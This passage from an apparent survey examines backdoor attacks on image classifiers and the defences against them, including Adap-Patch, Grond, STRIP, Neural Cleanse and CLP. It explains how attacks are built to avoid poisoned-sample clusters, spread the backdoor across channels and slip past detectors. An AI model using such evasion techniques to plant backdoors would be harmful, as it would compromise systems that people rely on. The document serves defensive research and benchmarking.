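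Qi and colleagues offer two explanations of why separation arises, which they regard as complementary. One is that the trigger has to overpower everything else in the image. To classify a patched truck as a frog despite its wheels, the network learns such a strong response to the patch that the response dominates the representation. *Demon in the Variant* supports this with an experiment on traffic signs. After training on data in which only images from one class were poisoned, the network assigned the target class to 98.7% of random images that carried the trigger but belonged to no class.

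The other explanation is that the network learns two unrelated tasks. It recognises frogs by their features and patched images by the patch, and training does not reward it for representing the two similarly.

Neither explanation shows that separation is unavoidable. Tran and colleagues argued only that their signatures present "a certain barrier" to an undetectable attack. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* proves that some separation must exist. If a model with a linear last layer has an ASR and a clean accuracy above zero, the difference between two of that layer's weight vectors gives a direction that separates at least one triggered representation from one clean one. But this direction exists because the model gives the two inputs different answers. It distinguishes a patched truck from an ordinary truck, whereas a filter has to distinguish the patched truck from real frogs, which receive the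 same answer.

### An attack designed to mix the groups

Qi and colleagues looked for attacks that keep poisoned and clean samples from forming separate groups by poisoning the training data alone. Their attacks label some triggered images correctly, so the network has to use the image's ordinary features as well as the trigger. They also vary and weaken the triggers in the training data, which scatters the poisoned samples in representation space, and use a stronger trigger at test time to keep the attack success rate (ASR) high.

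They compared two such attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, with six existing ones on CIFAR-10, using a small network, ResNet-20. Each attack had 150 samples with the target label, and the figures are averages over three runs. Among the existing attacks, ISSBA and Dynamic give each image its own trigger, and CL is a clean-label attack.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Removed by Spectral Signature | Removed by Activation Clustering | Removed by SCAn | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR before and after SPECTRE |
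|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.9% → 0.8% |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 97.5% → 7.7% |
| CL | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.6% → 1.6% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 95.3% → 1.0% |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% → 1.7% |
| Blend | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 89.0% → 5.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 76.5% → 69.0% |
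| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% → 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from the six older attacks and almost none from the two new ones. The silhouette scores show the same divide, but they don't predict how well the weaker defences do. Activation Clustering removed a third of the poison for TaCT and none for ISSBA, although ISSBA has the higher score. The many figures close to 33% and 67% suggest that these defences found nearly all the poison in one or two of the three runs and none in the others. If so, a single run would be weak evidence about separability.

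Blend is among the oldest attacks in the comparison, but its poisoned samples separate less from clean ones than those of supposedly more advanced attacks. SPECTRE still removed 84% of Blend's poisoned samples when there were only 50, so reducing their number alone does not hide the attack.

Mixing the groups lowers the attack success rate (ASR), as does moving samples closer to the centre. Without any correctly labelled triggered images, Adap-Blend had an ASR of 89.0%, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned samples. With 150 such images, the ASR was 76.5% and SPECTRE removed 6.9%. With 450, SPECTRE removed none, but the ASR fell to 56.5%. Concealment also weakened considerably when Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled samples to 1,000, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger anyway.

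When Qi and colleagues fitted a linear SVM to samples labelled as poisoned or clean, the two groups still differed, though much less than for ordinary attacks. Some of this difference may come from fitting and testing the boundary on the same samples. The experiment shows that a defender cannot count on finding two clusters, but it does not show whether an attacker who only supplies data can make the groups identical.

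### Measuring dominance instead of distance

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, reply that poisoned and clean samples are still separable and that earlier defences measured separability badly. An attacker can bring poisoned and clean representations closer together, but a backdoor still has to change the network's output. *BARBIE* therefore measures how strongly one representation dominates another when the two are mixed.

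They cut the network at a middle layer and call the later layers the tail. If the tail assigns representation v_b to class b and v_k to class k, the relative competition score is the smallest β for which it assigns the mixture (1 − β)v_b + βv_k to class k. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the tail is linear and its "frog" score minus its "truck" score is 2 for a frog and −2 for an ordinary truck. An equal mixture is then enough to change the label from "frog" to "truck", so β is 0.5. If the difference is 8 for a patched truck, the mixture has to be 80% ordinary truck before the tail labels it "truck", so β is 0.8.

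Unlike centre distance, β doesn't depend on the scale of the representation, because any rescaling affects the mixture in the same way.

*BARBIE* assumes the defender has no images, clean or poisoned. For each class, the defender searches for one representation that the tail assigns to that class as strongly as possible, and another that also suppresses all other classes, which tends to bring out the backdoor. The defender then computes β for every pair of classes and compares the values with those from networks known to be clean.

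In a preliminary test with real samples, a clean network had average scores of 0.52 and 0.44 for two classes. The target class scored abnormally high (0.65) under an ordinary patch attack and abnormally low (0.35) under Adap-Patch. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean more separation, and the defender needs clean networks for comparison.

In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained 200 backdoored networks for each attack and 200 clean ones on each of four datasets. Their method detected at least 99.6% of the networks with Adap-Patch and all of those with Adap-Blend, and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.7% of the clean ones. It did less well against DRUPE, which attacks networks that learn representations without labels and trains them to make the distributions of poisoned and clean representations similar. The method detected 74.4% of the DRUPE networks on one dataset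 and 86.0% on another, and wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues also devised two attacks against their own method. One trains the network to represent triggered images like clean ones, and the other spreads the triggered images out in representation space. Detection stayed above 99% for both. Neither attack trains the network directly to produce normal competition scores. An attacker who controls the training could try this, and it would be a harder test.

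These results don't contradict those of Qi and colleagues, who ask whether someone can distinguish poisoned from clean samples within one network. Zhang and colleagues ask whether someone can distinguish a backdoored network from clean ones. A customer who uses *BARBIE* can reject a backdoored network, but won't learn which training images to delete.

### Looking for separation elsewhere

Other recent work also accepts that the usual representation space may not be enough to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) screen samples layer by layer in *TED++* and warn that attackers can exploit subtle differences in distance. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* traces how each training sample influences the network's weights. Poisoned and clean samples separate more clearly by influence than by representation, with silhouette scores 122% higher on average.

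The defender can also train a network specifically to increase the separation between poisoned and clean samples. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), the defender trains a reference network that is biased towards the backdoor, then uses the two clusters in its representation space to recover clean images of the target class. An attack that mixes poisoned and clean samples in an ordinary network may not mix them in this one.

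Poisoned and clean samples can mix even when the attacker doesn't try to hide the poisoned ones. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applied Activation Clustering to speech models that perform several tasks at once, and when the attack targeted the speaker's age, the poisoned samples formed no apparent cluster. Some defences still assume separation. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) bases its theoretical guarantees partly on a minimum distance between the clean and poisoned centres of each contaminated class, and calls its assumptions "mild", but a defender can't assume that distance against an attack like Adap-Patch.

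## What other defences look for: inputs, learning speed and weights

Making poisoned samples overlap with clean ones in representation space protects an attack only from defences that examine that space. Other defences examine the images, the network's outputs, the course of training or the weights, so what counts as "hidden" depends on the defence.

### Changes to the image

In the most literal sense, a backdoor attack is stealthy if people don't notice its trigger. Tajalli and colleagues estimate how noticeable a trigger is with ten measures of the difference between an image x and its triggered version T(x). The simplest use only the changes in pixel values. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

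A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 values. This table compares three invented triggers, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trigger | Total change (ℓ1) | ℓ2 | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 × 3 patch that changes each of its 27 values by 0.8 | 21.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| A blended picture that changes every value by 0.1 | 307.2 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
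| Faint noise that changes every value by 0.03 | 92.2 | 1.7 | 0.03 |

The patch has the smallest total change of the three but the largest single change, so whether it ranks as the best or worst hidden depends on the measure. Tajalli and colleagues found the same for real patch triggers.

Two popular measures try to come closer to human vision. SSIM compares the images in small windows and is 1 if they are identical. In each window it equals

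(2μ_xμ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)),

where the μ's are the average brightness of the two images, the σ²'s their variances, σ_xy their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. If a trigger brightens every pixel by 0.1 in a window with an average brightness of 0.5, the variances stay the same and SSIM only falls to about 0.98, although the total change is large. A patch lowers SSIM sharply, but only in the windows it touches. LPIPS gives both images to a separate network, trained on ordinary pictures, and measures how far apart their internal representations are.

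None of these measures captures whether a change looks suspicious. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that a trigger can pass for a natural part of the scene, such as sunglasses on a face or graffiti on a sign. They add that visibility often doesn't matter, because nobody looks at the images a deployed network receives. Someone may look at the training images, though, and some attacks use a fainter trigger there than at test time, so the score depends on which images the evaluator measures.

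An invisible trigger does little to hide a poisoned image if the label is plainly wrong, such as "frog" on a picture of a truck. Clean-label attacks avoid this mismatch, but in Tajalli and colleagues' comparison they changed the images more than most other attacks did.

### Answers that survive blending

STRIP checks images while the network is in use. It relies on the fact that an ordinary trigger works on any image. The defender blends each incoming image separately with typically 100 clean ones and gives the blends to the network. When a truck is blended with a cat or a ship, the network's prediction usually has low confidence. If the truck carries the patch, so do the blends, and the network labels all of them "frog" with high confidence.

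For each blend, the network gives every class i a probability y_i, and the defender calculates the entropy −Σ y_i log₂ y_i. The entropy is 0 if one class gets all the probability and 1 if two classes get half each. An image's score is the average entropy over all its blends, and a low score suggests a trigger.

The defender can set the threshold with clean images alone. For one CIFAR-10 network, clean images had an average score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images fall below about 0.28, so a defender who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate flags every image below that score. STRIP then missed none of 2,000 triggered images. When the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same false-alarm rate.

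Gao and colleagues explain their method in terms of how much the network's answers vary across blends, but their formula measures the uncertainty within each answer. If a network labelled three blends "cat", "ship" and "dog", each with probability 1, the score would be 0, just as for a triggered image. The method works because blending a clean image usually lowers the network's confidence as well as changing its answer.

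STRIP struggles to detect triggers whose effect depends on the rest of the image, while a trigger's visibility hardly matters. When the trigger was 90% transparent and almost imperceptible, STRIP missed only 0.1% of the triggered images, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Triggers that work only on certain classes, like TaCT's, are much harder to detect. Gao and colleagues trained a network that classified triggered images from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but did so for only 12.4% of triggered trucks. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered images to study.

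### Poisoned samples that the network learns too fast

A defender who controls the training can watch how quickly the network learns each sample. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested nine attacks, each on a copy of CIFAR-10 with 10% of the samples poisoned, and recorded the training loss. The loss is low when the network gives a sample's label a high probability. In every case, it fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes through the data.

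Their explanation is that a fixed link between a trigger and a label is much easier to learn than what frogs look like. They argue that attackers can't avoid this weakness, since a trigger that is hard to learn would work less well or require more poisoned samples.

Discarding the samples with the lowest loss would miss some poisoned samples early in training, when their loss is still high, and would remove many clean ones later, when their loss is low too. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap in loss between clean and poisoned samples. During the first 20 of 100 passes, whenever a sample's loss falls below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for its label), the training pushes it back up. Clean samples stay near that level, while many poisoned ones fall below it anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, the network learns from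 the other samples as usual but is trained to get the set-aside samples wrong. This weakens the link between trigger and label, even for poisoned samples the defender has missed.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 7.7% without lowering average clean accuracy. For the patch attack, the ASR fell to 3.0%, compared with 11.2% when the researchers removed the suspicious samples and retrained the network.

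By this standard, a poisoned sample is well hidden if the network learns it no faster than a clean one. But an attack's average learning speed did not predict how well the attack survived the defence. The three attacks that the network learned most slowly all ended with an attack success rate (ASR) below 0.1%, whereas Blend, which it learned within two passes through the training data, kept an ASR of 16.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to isolate because its pattern merges with the background and resembles something a clean image might contain.

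Wu and colleagues also observed fast learning of poisoned samples in their benchmark, but in some cases with the patch attack, the loss was no lower on poisoned samples than on clean ones. The signal may depend on conditions such as the poisoning rate, and 10% is a high rate. In the example with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, the 1% that the defender sets aside would include at least 400 clean images.

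### A small pattern that works on every image

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a test for customers who receive a finished network and can't observe its training. It requires only the network and some clean images. Making a clean network label every picture "frog" should take a large change to the pictures, but a change the size of the trigger is enough if the network has a backdoor that produces that label.

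The defender treats each class t in turn as a possible target and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign nearly all images to it. The pattern consists of colours Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image x, it gives (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, so the pattern replaces a pixel completely where m is 1 and leaves it alone where m is 0. The search minimises

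loss(t, F((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the loss is low if the network F gives the answer t, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. During the search, the defender adjusts λ so that the pattern works on at least 99% of the images.

The last step is to check whether any class has an unusually small mask. The anomaly index of a class is the distance between its mask size and the median mask size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances across all classes. Wang and colleagues consider a class infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

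Suppose the mask sizes for nine classes are 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 and 75, and the size for "frog" is 12. The median of all ten sizes is 63 and the median distance from it is 5, so the index for "frog" is 51/(1.4826 × 5), or about 6.9. One extreme value barely affects a median, but it could inflate a standard deviation enough to make the small mask look normal.

In the original experiments, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. But for a network that recognises 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 people whom nobody had targeted. This is likely with a threshold of 2, which would flag about 2.3% of the classes, or 29 people, by chance if the sizes followed a normal distribution.

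The search may not recover the attacker's trigger. In one network, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the defender's mask had a size of 311. The search can also find a working pattern where there is no backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows one for the unpoisoned "airplane" class of a CIFAR-10 network. The pattern looks like an aeroplane and makes the network predict that class.

An attack evades Neural Cleanse if the smallest pattern that makes the model predict the target class is no smaller than the pattern needed for any other class. This favours triggers that cover a large area. The invented patch from the table has the smallest total change, but a mask of size 9 is enough to reproduce it. The faint noise covers all 1,024 pixels and needs a mask of at least 31. Gao and colleagues list large triggers as a weakness of the method. Neural Cleanse is still a common check, and *Poison-then-Hide*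 (2026), which studies attacks on networks that others reuse as building blocks, includes a version of it.

### Channels that react to the trigger

Most image networks in these studies consist of convolutional layers. Each layer has many channels, which are filters that respond to particular patterns anywhere in the image. Papers often call these channels neurons. If only a few channels carry the backdoor, a defender can disable them by setting their weights to zero, which is called pruning.

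Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced two ways of measuring a channel's part in a backdoor. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average difference that the trigger makes to the channel's output. For channel k and a set D of test images,

TAC_k = (1/|D|) Σ ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖₂,

where F_k(x) is the channel's output for image x and the sum runs over all images in D. Calculating it requires the trigger, so researchers can use it to study attacks, but defenders normally can't.

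The other measure requires only the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that causes it. A channel with a high constant can react strongly to a small change in the image, as a channel that detects a small trigger has to. The exact constant is hard to calculate, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound (UCLC). For channel k in layer l, it is

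‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1}),

where w_k is the list of the channel's own weights and σ(W_i) is the most that layer i can stretch any input. If two earlier layers can stretch their inputs by factors of 2 and 3, a channel with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has a bound of 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. One with weights 3 and 4 has a bound of 30. Within a layer, the stretching factors are the same for every channel, so only the channel's own weights affect the comparison.

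The CLP defence prunes every channel that lies more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. It used no images and took about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

In a network with the patch attack, channels with a high TAC mostly had a high UCLC too. But UCLC is only an upper bound on how strongly a channel could react to some change, which may not be the trigger. Like centre distance, it also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a channel's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles the bound but usually leaves the network's answers unchanged.

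Pruning outliers is also vulnerable to masking. If a share p of a layer's channels have the same high value and the rest have the same low value, the high ones lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average. This is 9.9 for 1% of the channels but only 3 for 10%, however large the gap between the two values. A backdoor is hidden from CLP when none of its channels stand out, so CLP could miss one spread evenly over a tenth of the channels.

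TAC and UCLC were made for convolutional channels. Tajalli and colleagues did not calculate either for ViT-Small, a transformer that has no such channels.

### Training a little longer

In fine-tuning, the defender trains the network further on clean images to overwrite the weights that a backdoor would need, without looking for any sign of one. A backdoor survives if this training leaves those weights largely unchanged.

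Fine-pruning combines the two approaches by removing channels that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tuning the rest. Zheng and colleagues tested fine-tuning and fine-pruning with 500 clean images and found that an attack could survive one defence but not the other. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a clean-label attack to 0.4% but left Blend at 70.3%, while fine-pruning reduced Blend to 3.2% but left the clean-label attack at 93.2%.

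Newer versions of fine-tuning are more selective. FT-SAM, for example, reduces unusually large weights, on the grounds that neurons with such weights tend to contribute to the backdoor.

### Twelve attacks and seventeen defences

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive test of attacks against these repairs. It examines 12 existing attacks and 17 defences and introduces an attack called Grond, but it does not report results for every combination. All 12 existing attacks were tested against the four pruning and five fine-tuning defences. For the five methods that judge whether a finished network has a backdoor, the paper reports results only against Grond. The other three defences, which look for poisoned or triggered images, were tested against Grond and two or three older attacks.

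This table shows ASRs for Grond and nine of the existing attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. The poisoning rate is 5% for attacks that use poisoned samples. Narcissus is a clean-label attack. SSDT works only on chosen classes and is meant to blend in with clean samples in representation space. The last column gives the number of defences, out of nine, that left an ASR of at least 60%.

| Attack | No defence | Average after pruning | Average after fine-tuning | Defences resisted |
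|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 2 |
| Blend | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% | 4 |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0 |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 0 |
| Dynamic | 97.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0 |
| SSDT | 90.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% | 4 |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% | 5 |
| DFBA | 100% | 5.0% | 54.6% | 2 |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 9 |

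Across the 12 existing attacks, the ASR stayed at 60% or more in only 24 of 108 attack-defence combinations. Half of those 24 involved fine-pruning or plain fine-tuning, the two simplest defences. FT-SAM reduced the ASR of all 12 attacks to below 24%.

WaNet, BppAttack and Dynamic, the attacks with the least visible triggers, resisted none of the defences, while Blend, whose trigger is plainly visible, resisted four. Xu and colleagues suspect that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger reaction inside the network to have any effect. Adap-Blend, which Qi and colleagues designed to mix poisoned and clean samples, still had an ASR of 99.6% after CLP. RNP, another pruning method, reduced this to 1.6% but also lowered clean accuracy by 14 percentage points.

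TAC suggests why the repairs worked. In the backdoored networks, a few of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer reacted to the trigger far more than the rest. For ten of the existing attacks, Xu and colleagues removed the backdoor by pruning these channels, and clean accuracy stayed high. This shows that the backdoor was concentrated in those channels, but they used the trigger to find them, and a real defender would have to locate them without it.

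The pattern was weaker on a harder dataset. In tests with a more recent network and 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, CLP barely affected two attacks that it had defeated on CIFAR-10. WaNet's ASR after CLP was 99.8%, compared with 2.1% on CIFAR-10, and SSDT's was 94.0%, compared with 1.2%. FT-SAM still defeated WaNet but left SSDT with an ASR of 76.0%.

### Hiding in three places at once

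Xu and colleagues call an attack comprehensively stealthy if it is stealthy in the input, the representation and the weights, but they offer no single score for this. Their attack, Grond, aims to meet this definition and assumes that the attacker controls the training. Its trigger changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, its poisoned samples keep their correct labels, and its training keeps the backdoor from depending on a few prominent channels.

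An experiment with part of the method removed shows how much the weights matter. On CIFAR-10 with the more recent network, the trigger had an ASR of about 97% before FT-SAM, whether or not training spread out the backdoor. After FT-SAM, the ASR was 2.4% without spreading and 92.0% with it. Since the trigger was the same, the difference must come from how the network stored the backdoor.

Methods that inspect trained networks also mostly failed to detect Grond. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 networks at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 1 of 20 at 0.5%. Two other methods flagged none at any poisoning rate.

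But one defence, which assumes that the defender has the poisoned training set and controls the training, did detect Grond at a poisoning rate of 5%. It found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged only 671 of 47,500 clean ones. At 0.5%, it found just 90 of 250 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 6,738 clean ones. Xu and colleagues assume that the customer receives only the finished network, so this defender is outside their main scenario. Grond's resistance also varied with the network design. In DenseNet121, another common design, FT-SAM reduced Grond's ASR to between 17% and 24%.

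Tajalli and colleagues, including Xu, later measured Grond alongside nine other attacks. Its TAC and UCLC were generally small, as intended, but its changes to the images were not. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, its ASR was only about 60% even at the higher of two poisoning rates, so it may have been inconspicuous there partly because the backdoor was weaker.

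## Survival: how much of the attack remains after a defence

Many papers call an attack stealthy if it still works after a defence, regardless of what the defence examines. He et al. define stealthiness by centre distance, but in the same appendix they also describe it more broadly as the extent to which defences can stop the attack. In their experiments, they measure how much each defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR), and write that a "smaller reduction means better resistance against defenses thus more stealthiness".

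*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Venom, an add-on that makes existing attacks harder to remove by pruning or fine-tuning. The paper uses a separate word for this property, "survivability", and distinguishes it from the stealthiness of the trigger and from "latent inseparability", the mixing of poisoned and clean samples in representation space. A separate word is useful because an attack can be easy to notice and hard to remove. Blend's trigger is plainly visible, yet Blend withstood four of the nine repairs that defeated WaNet.

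### Measures of survival

Let A be the attack success rate before a defence and A′ the rate afterwards. The simplest measure of survival is A′ itself, but survival can also be measured by the absolute drop, A − A′, or the relative drop, (A − A′)/A. When A is near 100%, the two drops are almost equal, and A′ is roughly 100% minus either one. With weaker attacks, the measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose a defence lowers one attack from 100% to 70% and another from 40% to 20%. The first attack has the higher remaining success rate and the smaller relative drop (30% against 50%), but the second has the smaller absolute drop (20 points against 30).

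Papers on detection usually report two other figures. The detection rate is the share of poisoned or triggered images that the defence flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. If a defender screens images while the network is in use, these figures translate fairly directly into survival. A screen that rejects 95% of triggered images leaves about a twentieth of the original ASR, provided it is equally likely to catch images whether the attack works on them or not. The figures for a training-set filter can't be converted in this way. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Spectral Signature caught about 63% of the poisoned samples for both ISSBA and TaCT, but only TaCT survived.

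BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, also uses a single number that combines ASR with clean accuracy, the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, A − A′) − max(0, C − C′) + 1) / 2,

where C and C′ are the clean accuracy before and after the defence. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that lowers the ASR from 100% to zero without harming accuracy scores 1. A high rating for the defence means that the attack survived badly.

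The formula treats a point of accuracy as equal to a point of ASR. If the ASR starts at 100%, a defence that lowers it to 20% without reducing accuracy scores 0.9, and so does one that lowers it to zero but reduces accuracy by 20 points. Few owners would consider the two equally good. A defence that makes the network useless can even score higher than no defence. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94% and a backdoor with "frog" as its target and an ASR of 100%. A defence that makes the network classify every image as "cat" lowers the ASR to zero and the accuracy to 10%. Its rating is (1 − 0.84 + 1)/2, or 0.58, compared with 0.5 for leaving the network unchanged.

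The rating cannot exceed (1 + A)/2, so it also depends on how strong the attack was before the defence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) converts detection results into DER to compare a detector with repair methods. Its best method averaged 0.97 overall but only 0.70 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Detection is harder with so little poison, but the attacks are usually weaker too, and even a perfect defence against an attack with an ASR of 50% can score at most 0.75. The comparison also uses the detection threshold that gives the highest rating, which a real defender couldn't find without knowing which images carry the trigger.

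A low ASR doesn't mean that the network classifies triggered images correctly. If it used to label a patched truck "frog" and now labels it "cat", the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore report robust accuracy too, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. In their results, CIFAR-10 had the fewest images that were neither successfully attacked nor correctly classified, followed by a set of traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They point out that the number of classes increases in the same order. But a cleanly trained network classifies only 58% of Tiny-ImageNet's test images correctly, so a defence is unlikely to restore the correct label for many more than that.

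### Random images against boundary images

He and colleagues compared boundary images with random ones on CIFAR-10 (ResNet18, 0.2% poisoning rate, five runs) and found that attacks using boundary images usually survived defences better. Spectral Signature lowered the patch attack's ASR from 99.9% to 0.5% with random images, and from 93.6% to 20.2% (23.2% in the appendix) with boundary images. The boundary images do better on all three measures. Across the eight defences in the appendix, the patch attack kept an average ASR of 31.3% with boundary images and 12.0% with random ones.

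It is less clear whether an attack that works one time in five has survived. An attacker who can submit many different photographs may need only one success, but an attacker with a single chance could not rely on the attack.

For Blend under Neural Cleanse, random images left a higher ASR, but boundary images had a smaller drop. The ASR fell 7.2 points with random images, from 89.7% to 82.5%, and 4.8 points with boundary images, from 86.5% to 81.7%. By He and colleagues' statement about reductions, boundary images made the attack stealthier here, although their table reports the remaining ASR, which favours random images. Neither difference between the image types is large enough to rule out chance, since the standard errors of the four ASR figures range from 0.6 to 1.7 points.

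Sometimes a defence helps the attacker. When He and colleagues used boundary images for Adap-Blend, SCAn raised the ASR from 73.6% to 81.5%, a difference well beyond the standard errors. The filter may have removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones, as Spectral Signature did in Hayase and colleagues' experiments. The drop in ASR is therefore −7.9 points. DER counts any rise in ASR as zero, so SCAn would get the same 0.5 as a defence that does nothing.

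Judging attacks by the drop also favours weak attacks. Tajalli and colleagues' failed BppAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, could drop by at most 4.7 points, so by that measure it would be far stealthier than the patch attack with boundary images. The relative drop removes this advantage but becomes unreliable when A is small, because a few images can change it a great deal. It is safer to check that an attack works before measuring whether it survives. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of BackdoorBench, does this in many of its comparisons by including only backdoored networks with an ASR of at least 90% before the defence.

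### Adap-Patch under eight defences

Qi and colleagues' Adap-Patch had the highest average ASR after He and colleagues' eight defences. This table gives the ASR (in %) after each defence when the attacker chose images at random.

| Defence | Patch | Blend | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 89.7 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Spectral Signature | 0.5 | 43.7 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 0.6 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 97.5 |
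| SCAn | 0.7 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 0.9 | 9.2 | 69.0 | 91.4 |
| STRIP | 0.4 | 54.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 16.8 | 57.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 75.2 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.1 | 82.5 | 72.4 | 2.2 |

Adap-Patch survives Spectral Signature, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE almost untouched. All four look for unusual representations, which the attack avoids producing. Fine-pruning doesn't affect it either. But STRIP, which tests whether the model's answer persists when the defender blends in other images, lowers its ASR to 21.3%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which singles out the samples that the network learns fastest, lowers it to 5.2%, and Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger, lowers it to 2.2%. A paper could therefore use correct measurements to call Adap-Patch extremely stealthy or easy to defeat, depending on whether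 it tested only the first four defences or only the last two.

Since no single defence can settle the matter, it is tempting to summarise the whole table. The next one does so in six ways.

| Summary over the eight defences | Patch | Blend | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR left | 12.0% | 61.0% | 55.1% | **63.2%** |
| Average drop, in points | 87.9 | 28.7 | **21.4** | 34.3 |
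| Lowest ASR left | 0.4% | **9.2%** | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Defences that left at least 60% | 1 | 4 | **6** | 5 |
| Defences that left at least 80% | 0 | 2 | 0 | **5** |
| Average ASR left, with the four representation filters counted as one | 18.8% | **65.5%** | 45.3% | 44.2% |

The bold figures mark the attack that survives best by each method, and three different attacks come first by at least one method. Adap-Blend has the smallest average drop, partly because it starts from only 76.5%. It comes first with a threshold of 60% and ties for last with a threshold of 80%, which it doesn't reach even without a defence.

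The last row shows how much the choice of defences matters. Four of the eight defences are filters that look for unusual representations. They make up half of the plain average, so it favours attacks that avoid producing such representations. When these four filters are counted as one defence, Adap-Patch falls from first place to third, and Blend, a 2017 attack that was not designed to evade any of these defences, comes first by a wide margin. Wu and colleagues also found Blend hard to remove. Its DER stayed low under most defences on all four datasets, while most defences scored highly against the patch attack.

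An attacker who doesn't know which defence to expect would want an average weighted by how often defenders use each method, but nobody has those frequencies. A defender who can run several methods in turn cares about the lowest figure. By that standard, all four attacks are badly hidden, since each falls below 10% under at least one defence.

Classifying a backdoor as "survived" or "removed" also requires a threshold. Xu, Xu and Zhu regard a backdoor as removed if the ASR is at most 5%. Of the 32 results in the first table, nine meet that standard and 16 have an ASR of at least 60%. The other seven, including Adap-Patch under STRIP, fall in between.

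### Existing defences and ordinary settings

A paper's claim that an attack survives "existing defences" covers only the defences that existed at the time. The first version of BackdoorBench, from 2022, contained 8 attacks and 9 defences. By January 2024, Wu and colleagues had implemented 16 attacks and 27 defences, and by July of that year they had implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences. Adding defences to the list can lower an attack's lowest remaining ASR but never raise it, while the average can move either way. One more filter that looks for clusters would probably raise Adap-Patch's average, and one more that looks for small triggers would lower it, although the attack itself would be the same.

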